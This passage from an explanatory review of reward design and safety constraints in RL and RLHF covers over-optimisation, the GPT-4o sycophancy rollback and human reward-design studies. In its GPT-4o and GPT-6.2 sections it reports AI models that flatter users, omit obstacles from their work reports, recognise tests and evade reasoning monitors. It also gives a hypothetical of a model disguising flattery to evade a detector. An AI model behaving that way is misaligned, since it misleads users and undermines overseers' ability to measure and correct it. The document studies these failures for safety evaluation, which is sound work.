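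Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, while weights of 5 or more improved safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. An untested weight in between might work well, but with an adjustable multiplier the designer doesn't have to search for one.

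### What later methods changed

Safe RLHF keeps the estimated average cost below a limit, but that estimate can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method gives no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. It proposes constraints that hold with high confidence, which is also the aim of the Seldonian algorithms tested on insulin dosing. If a learned cost model measures the harm, however, the assurance covers only what that model classifies as harm.

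Dai and colleagues also trained on single exchanges, but people hold long conversations in which harm can build up. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the interaction as continuing indefinitely, with discounted rewards and costs. Its two algorithms learn directly from human comparisons, without fitting a reward model. Earlier methods had only experimental support, but these come with proofs that training converges to the best policy within the limits, and that the number of training steps and human comparisons needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

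A method without a reward model must find out which changes to the language model help. One way is to make small random changes to the model's parameters, collect responses from the altered versions, and ask people which responses are better. Some altered versions may be more harmful than the model being trained, and people will read their responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training, including the altered versions, to meet all the harmlessness limits. It proves that its algorithm meets this requirement with high probability.

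The algorithm builds on interior-point methods, which start inside the limits and apply a penalty that grows as the model approaches them. They therefore need a starting model that is already safe enough. Alpaca-7B would not have been safe enough under any sensible limit, because more than half of its test responses were labelled harmful.

Agnihotri extends the approach to several outcomes. His algorithm, MOPO, maximises one outcome while keeping each of the others above its own threshold, and it works on models with billions of parameters. He tested it on summarisation and on an assistant task, in one case with three outcomes. Varying the harmlessness threshold produces a series of models with different trade-offs, so the people responsible can compare them before choosing a threshold.

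### When the score rises and the responses get worse

All the methods that use a learned score share a problem called *over-optimisation*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the point beyond which raising the learned score lowers the true score. Responses improve as the learned score rises to that point, but then the language model increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates.

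Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its choices. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored them with the gold model, which they did not use for any further training.

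They tried both reinforcement learning and a simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL.

Here α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results would be as follows.

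| Responses to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The proxy score of the chosen response can only rise as the number of responses grows, so a developer who watched only that score would choose from 22,000 responses and get a result hardly better than choosing from six.

Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a similar rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models to reduce overoptimization, and notes that larger proxies and more training data also help. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple formula for its effect, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out.

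*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in the results of *direct alignment* methods, which train the language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It adds that the KL penalty alone has not been enough to prevent over-optimisation. The 2026 methods that collect new human comparisons during training may over-optimise less, because people judge the model's current responses, but those comparisons cost money at every step.

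### Answer length

Longer answers are a common side effect of training on comparisons. People often prefer the longer of two answers because it covers more, so a model can raise its score by padding. A designer could subtract a small amount from the reward for every word, or set a limit on length. A limit on average length would still allow some very long answers if most were very short.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. One plausible reason is that length is only one of the features that raise a learned score more than they should. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it by sounding more certain, which is harder to measure. Limiting length is still useful because long answers take time to read, but a model that writes short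 answers may be exploiting its reward in some other way.

### Stopping before the score misleads

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2023, which is to stop raising each reward at the point where it no longer predicts quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to apply it with a single learned reward model:

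1. Train the language model to maximise the reward model's score, with no KL penalty.
2. Score the resulting responses with a gold model as well, and find the reward at which the gold score peaks. This is the *proxy point*.
3. Train again, this time keeping the language model as close as possible to the starting model while its reward reaches the proxy point.

The last step reverses the usual problem by constraining the reward and maximising closeness to the starting model. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a target for the reward, and exceeding that target brings no benefit. Doctors treat HbA1c similarly when they aim for a range rather than the lowest value they can reach, as in the standard arm of ACCORD.

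Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, each with its own target. This avoids fixed weights, but the targets may depend on one another. For example, if two scores both rise with length, each may stop being informative at a lower level when training raises both than when it raises only one.

The remedy also needs a trustworthy measure to locate the proxy point, and that measure is then no longer fully independent. Because the developer chooses the cap that gives the highest gold score, that score will somewhat overstate the final model's quality. A fair estimate requires fresh judgements.

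### Why some outcomes should stay out of training

Over-optimisation is a reason to report an auxiliary outcome without training on it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are flattering, and an automatic detector flags 80 of those. If the developer only reports the detector's count, it is a reasonable guide to the true number.

Now suppose the developer penalises every flagged answer in training. The model stops writing those 80 answers, but replaces 40 of them with subtler flattery that the detector misses. The detector now flags none, although 60 answers are still flattering. Training has reduced the flattery by 40%, but the developer would conclude that it had disappeared, and can no longer use the detector to measure what remains.

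It is better to train on one measure and report another that training cannot influence than to give up a 40% reduction in a serious harm to protect a measurement. Safe RLHF did roughly this by training on the cost model and reporting human labels, though the raters followed the same definition of harm in both cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends that developers evaluate the finished system with held-out human judgements, prompts designed to provoke failures, and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

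The case for leaving a measure out of training is stronger when it is the only good measure of an outcome, particularly if the behaviour is easy to disguise. Even a measure that is only reported can become less reliable if it is used to choose between models. A team that builds 20 candidate models and releases the one with the lowest flattery count is doing best-of-n selection on that count. This applies far less optimization pressure than a full training run, but the chosen model will probably look somewhat better than it is.

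### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed review.

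OpenAI trains its models on a reward with several terms, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour. The update added a term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new term probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

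Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the effects of separate changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one under the old reward, and two changes each move the gap 0.6 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.4 points more after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points more after both. A composite reward therefore needs testing as a whole after every change to its terms.

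The table sets out what OpenAI knew before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users.

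The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward term was also based on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval should do well on such a test. The test could therefore miss the same problems as the reward, just as a proxy reward model can't be used to find its own errors.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, although none of them named sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Clinical trials can log such observations in their adverse event records. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data than to the testers' observations, and later said that its decision to release was wrong.

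The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

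Users give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from bad personal advice may take months to appear. A reward based on thumbs ratings therefore has much the same effect as a very low discount factor. A longer horizon would help only if OpenAI also had a signal for the later harm.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It did not publish a level of sycophancy or deception at which it would block a release.

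### The GPT-6.2 release

By 2026, OpenAI was testing separately for several kinds of deception towards users and listing them in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, lists Blocker Deception and Broken Search Tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also includes Blocker Deception.

That card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's examples of such actions for the earlier model were unauthorised transactions and data loss. But in two tests, the new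 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A single alignment score could have hidden the rise in omissions, since a fall in improper actions might have offset it. With separate measures, a company that uses the models for unsupervised work can see that it should check their reports more carefully.

Omissions also make other outcomes harder to measure, as unrecorded night-time lows did in the insulin example. If a user asks a model to analyse ten files and it finds only nine but doesn't mention the missing one, the user may rate the work as complete. The omission then raises the satisfaction score and lowers the recorded failure rate.

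OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Someone who runs the same model without those instructions can't rely on the lower omission rate.

Test results may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that a similar score from a newer model means safety is getting worse, though this is a judgement about the trend rather than a measurement. Developers can look for a gap between behaviour in tests and in real use by checking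 a random sample of real tasks and comparing the model's reports with the files and logs.

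## Studies of designers: how people write and check specifications

Researchers have run a few small studies of how people choose rewards, weights and limits like those described so far. The studies gave participants simulated tasks to specify, such as keeping an agent fed, landing a spacecraft or moving a suitcase with a robot. None asked participants to define a side effect or set a limit on one, so any lesson for auxiliary outcomes is an inference.

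### Experts tuning rewards by trial and error

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, for an hour each. The participants trained an agent in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

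Twenty-five participants wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote one that worked in every layout. The main cause of failure was ranking the four states from best to worst and turning the ranking into numbers, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and 1 for neither. Because training maximises the total reward over time, the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

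A designer who assigns weights to side effects could easily make the same mistake. In the vasopressin reward described earlier, one death counted as worse than one missed reduction in norepinephrine, but enough hourly reductions could outweigh a death.

Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22 people they could assess, a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, and the submitted one gave about 1,000. The figure of 15 may be somewhat high, because using three algorithms gave each person's submitted reward three chances to be beaten.

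A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well they trained an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A weight on a side effect that works well in one training set-up may therefore fail in the next. A limit such as "under 4% of the time" keeps its meaning when the algorithm changes, although the multiplier that enforces it will change.

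In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for checking a reward before training. An expert ranks some examples of behaviour, and the designer counts the pairs that the reward puts in the same order (*P*) and in the opposite order (*Q*). If there are no ties, the score is

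(*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*),

which runs from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of 0.67.

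Twelve examples make 66 pairs, and one wrong pair would still leave the score at 0.97. The score can therefore be high even if the wrong pair is the only one that involves a serious harm. The designer should check the disputed pairs as well as the score, and make sure some of the examples contain the harm.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the same food-and-water world. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the score helps when the ranking is correct, but not how well it works when a real expert makes mistakes in the ranking.

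Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners tuned all eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. This time a person, one of the authors, supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of video clips. Rewards from the six participants who saw the score produced a successful landing 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the five who didn't see it (one-sided *p* = 0.042). The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, so one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been considerably narrower. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

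An expert only needs to recognise bad behaviour to rank examples or to score bad days for a Seldonian algorithm. Doctors may find this easier than choosing weights, but neither study tested doctors.

### Goals and rewards from non-experts

For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a video of a simulated robot or self-driving car and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They did this once with a *goal*, a list of facts that must be true at the end, and once with a *reward*, which gave points for particular actions and facts. A separate group read an objective and picked the matching video from three.

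| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an objective, main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, with points for facts only | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that people handle rewards about as well as goals. The two follow-up writing studies support this, but they are too small to rule out a large difference. With 10 of 15 people correct in the third row, the true rate could be from 38% to 88%. The preference for goals was clearer. In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to write than rewards, and writing them took little more than half as long.

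The most common error with goals was including a condition that was true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. Participants wanted to describe what should happen during the task, but a goal covers only the final state. Many auxiliary outcomes also concern what happens during the task. A patient who has a seizure from low glucose on day two can still meet the goal of having glucose in range at discharge, so a goal needs separate limits on earlier events.

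### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward, train a policy, read the results and revise. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), such rewards typically far surpass those written by people. But a high score didn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. A simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The robot scored poorly on a second measure in the same benchmark, based on human preferences. Reporting such a measure alongside the reward can warn designers of this kind of behaviour.

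Watching the robot was a weaker check. Two raters, both authors on the paper, judged from video clips whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings matched the benchmark fairly well for simple object handling (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36), probably because force is hard to see on video. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but measuring force with a sensor and setting a limit on it would have been more useful here than adding another rater.

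Describing the objective in more detail may not help language models write better reward functions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested language models on three tasks, including insulin dosing. Rewards written from an extremely detailed description of the objective were often no closer to the intended reward than rewards written with no description of it.

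Their own method uses choices instead. Language models first propose a short list of measurable outcomes. The program then generates pairs of hypothetical results that differ in at most two of these outcomes, has the user pick the better result in each pair, and fits weights to the choices. For insulin, the choice might be between 80% of time in range with 3% low and 85% in range with 6% low. These are policies A and B from the first insulin example, and choosing A implies a penalty for low glucose above about 1.7, without the user having to name a number. The resulting rewards matched the intended ones better than directly written rewards did. However, formulas or a language model made the choices in these tests, so it is unknown how consistently patients would choose.

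*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests a way for non-experts to list outcomes. The designer asks why each objective matters until the answers reach basic aims, then finds something measurable for each aim. If a measure is easy to game, the designer adds others so that it is hard to game them all at once. To keep the list short, the designer draws a causal diagram and can drop an outcome if the list already covers all its direct causes.

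This last step is risky when the outcomes are harms. In ACCORD, a diagram showing high HbA1c as the cause of heart attacks and death would have justified dropping deaths from the list, but the deaths revealed the problem. A designer can shorten the list of reward terms this way, but should still report the serious outcomes at the end of the causal chain.

### Stating how often an event may happen

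In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) let the designer limit how often events occur instead of choosing weights for them. The designer writes a yes-or-no test for each event, such as "the character is standing in lava", and sets the largest share of time steps on which it may occur. Each event has a cost of 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the event's frequency. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each limit.

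Roy and colleagues worked with the games company Ubisoft and tested the idea on characters that had to reach a target. They first looked for fixed weights that produced the required behaviour, trying every combination of seven values per weight.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | Many |
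| Also stay out of lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 |
| Also keep enough energy 99% of the time | 343 | 0 |

With adjustable multipliers, one training run met five limits and reached the target. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that run lasted 10 million steps and each fixed-weight run only 3 million. A finer grid might also have found weights that worked. But the 343 fixed-weight runs already took over a billion steps in total, about 100 times as many as the run with adjustable multipliers.

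The method needed two changes before it could handle five limits. Ordinary multipliers can keep growing as long as a limit is unmet. When Roy and colleagues temporarily set an impossible limit, the multiplier grew until training collapsed. They therefore rescaled the multipliers and the weight on the main task so that they add up to 1.

The second problem was that the character learned to respect all five limits but never reached the target. Roy and colleagues added a minimum success rate of 99% and let the multiplier on that constraint strengthen the main reward. A medical specification needs a similar minimum, because a program that never gives insulin will meet a limit on low glucose caused by insulin.

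A limit on the share of time steps is easy to state, but like other limits on averages, it doesn't control how the events are spread across patients. Roy and colleagues did not test whether designers understand such limits or choose them well.

### A complete specification for one adverse event

A limit also needs a definition of the event and a rule for deciding whether the policy has met the limit. Festor and colleagues, for example, defined dangerous doses precisely for the AI Clinician but set no limit on how often they may occur. The specification below is for a program that recommends insulin in hospital. All the numbers in it are invented.

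| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Definition | At least one glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, counting each patient once |
| Time window | From the first dose to the end of day 5 |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards who need insulin |
| Comparison policy | Usual dosing by ward doctors |
| Limit | At most 2 percentage points above the comparison rate |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
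| Data source | Bedside meter readings four times a day, in a randomised trial with 1,000 patients per group |
| Action on breach | Doctors return to usual dosing the same day, and an independent board reviews the events |

Suppose 40 patients in the program's group have the event and 38 in the comparison group. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.87. The upper confidence bound is

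0.2 + 1.645 × 0.87 = 1.6 points,

which is below 2, so the program passes. The next table changes one item at a time.

| Item changed | New version | Program | Comparison | Upper bound (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1.6 | Pass |
| Definition | Below 70 mg/dL | 18.0% | 15.0% | 5.7 | Fail |
| Time window | To day 30 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.1 | Fail |
| Population | Kidney disease only, 200 per group | 8.0% | 5.0% | 7.0 | Fail |
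| Comparison policy | 1,000 patients dosed by specialists | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.8 | Fail |
| Limit | 1 point | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1.6 | Fail |
| Confidence level | 99% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 2.2 | Fail |
| Data source | Continuous glucose sensor | 7.0% | 5.5% | 3.3 | Fail |

A developer who started with any of the failing versions could have made it pass by changing one item after seeing the results. The hospital should therefore settle every item before the trial begins.

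The program can fail without being harmful. With 200 patients per group, the margin of error would be 3.6 points even if both groups had a rate of 5%, so the program would fail for lack of data. The hospital could recruit more patients with kidney disease or keep those patients on usual dosing. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens the margin as much as halving the number of patients.

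The sensor result deserves more attention than the others because it uses the same definition and patients. Four meter readings a day miss most lows at night, which is partly why the program passed when it was judged by the meter. In the 30-day version, the extra events could come from doses that patients continued at home, and the hospital has to decide whether the program is responsible for those.

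Changing the action that follows a breach would not change whether a breach is found, but it could still affect many patients. If the rule gave the developer 90 days to respond, a hospital group that starts 20 patients a day on the program would start another 1,800 in that time.

The same specification can guide training, with a limit tighter than 2 points and the trial data kept for the final test.

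### Reward Reports and who sets the limits

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes that designers document what a system will optimise before anyone uses it, so that regulators and the people affected can discuss it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a document that the team keeps updating after release. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, implementation, evaluation and maintenance plans.

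Several of its questions apply directly to auxiliary outcomes. The team lists the measures in the reward and the "oversight metrics" that it monitors but leaves out of the reward, and explains why. It states which safety standards the system must meet and where they came from. It also names events that will trigger a review, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold, and records every later change and the reason for it. All eight items in the insulin specification would fit into such a report.

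Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for several systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Their questions about it include which outputs would make the designers take it offline and who could veto its operation. They did not test whether teams that write these reports build safer systems. OpenAI had written rules against sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a report would have helped only if it had also required OpenAI to measure sycophancy and given someone the power to stop the release.

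Gilbert and colleagues write that the choice of what to optimise "amounts to a political decision", because it distributes risks among different people. This is a good reason not to let the developer set the limits, since the developer benefits from loose ones. In the insulin example, patients and clinicians are better placed to decide which events matter and how many extra events the benefits would justify. Statisticians can work out how many patients are needed to check the limit. The independent board should decide whether the limit has been breached, since the developer and the hospital both have an interest in continuing.

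A committee can also set limits that are too strict. Under the 1-point limit in the table, a program would be rejected even though its event rate was almost the same as the doctors', and patients would lose whatever benefit it offered. The committee should see the expected benefit and the necessary trial size before it chooses a limit. Patients will still disagree about the right balance, so the shared limit should be a maximum that individual patients can ask to lower.

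The studies of designers don't test these arguments about incentives and knowledge. In a direct test, clinicians and patients would specify the same treatment once with weights and once with limits. Researchers would then compare the harms under each trained policy with the harms the participants had meant to accept.
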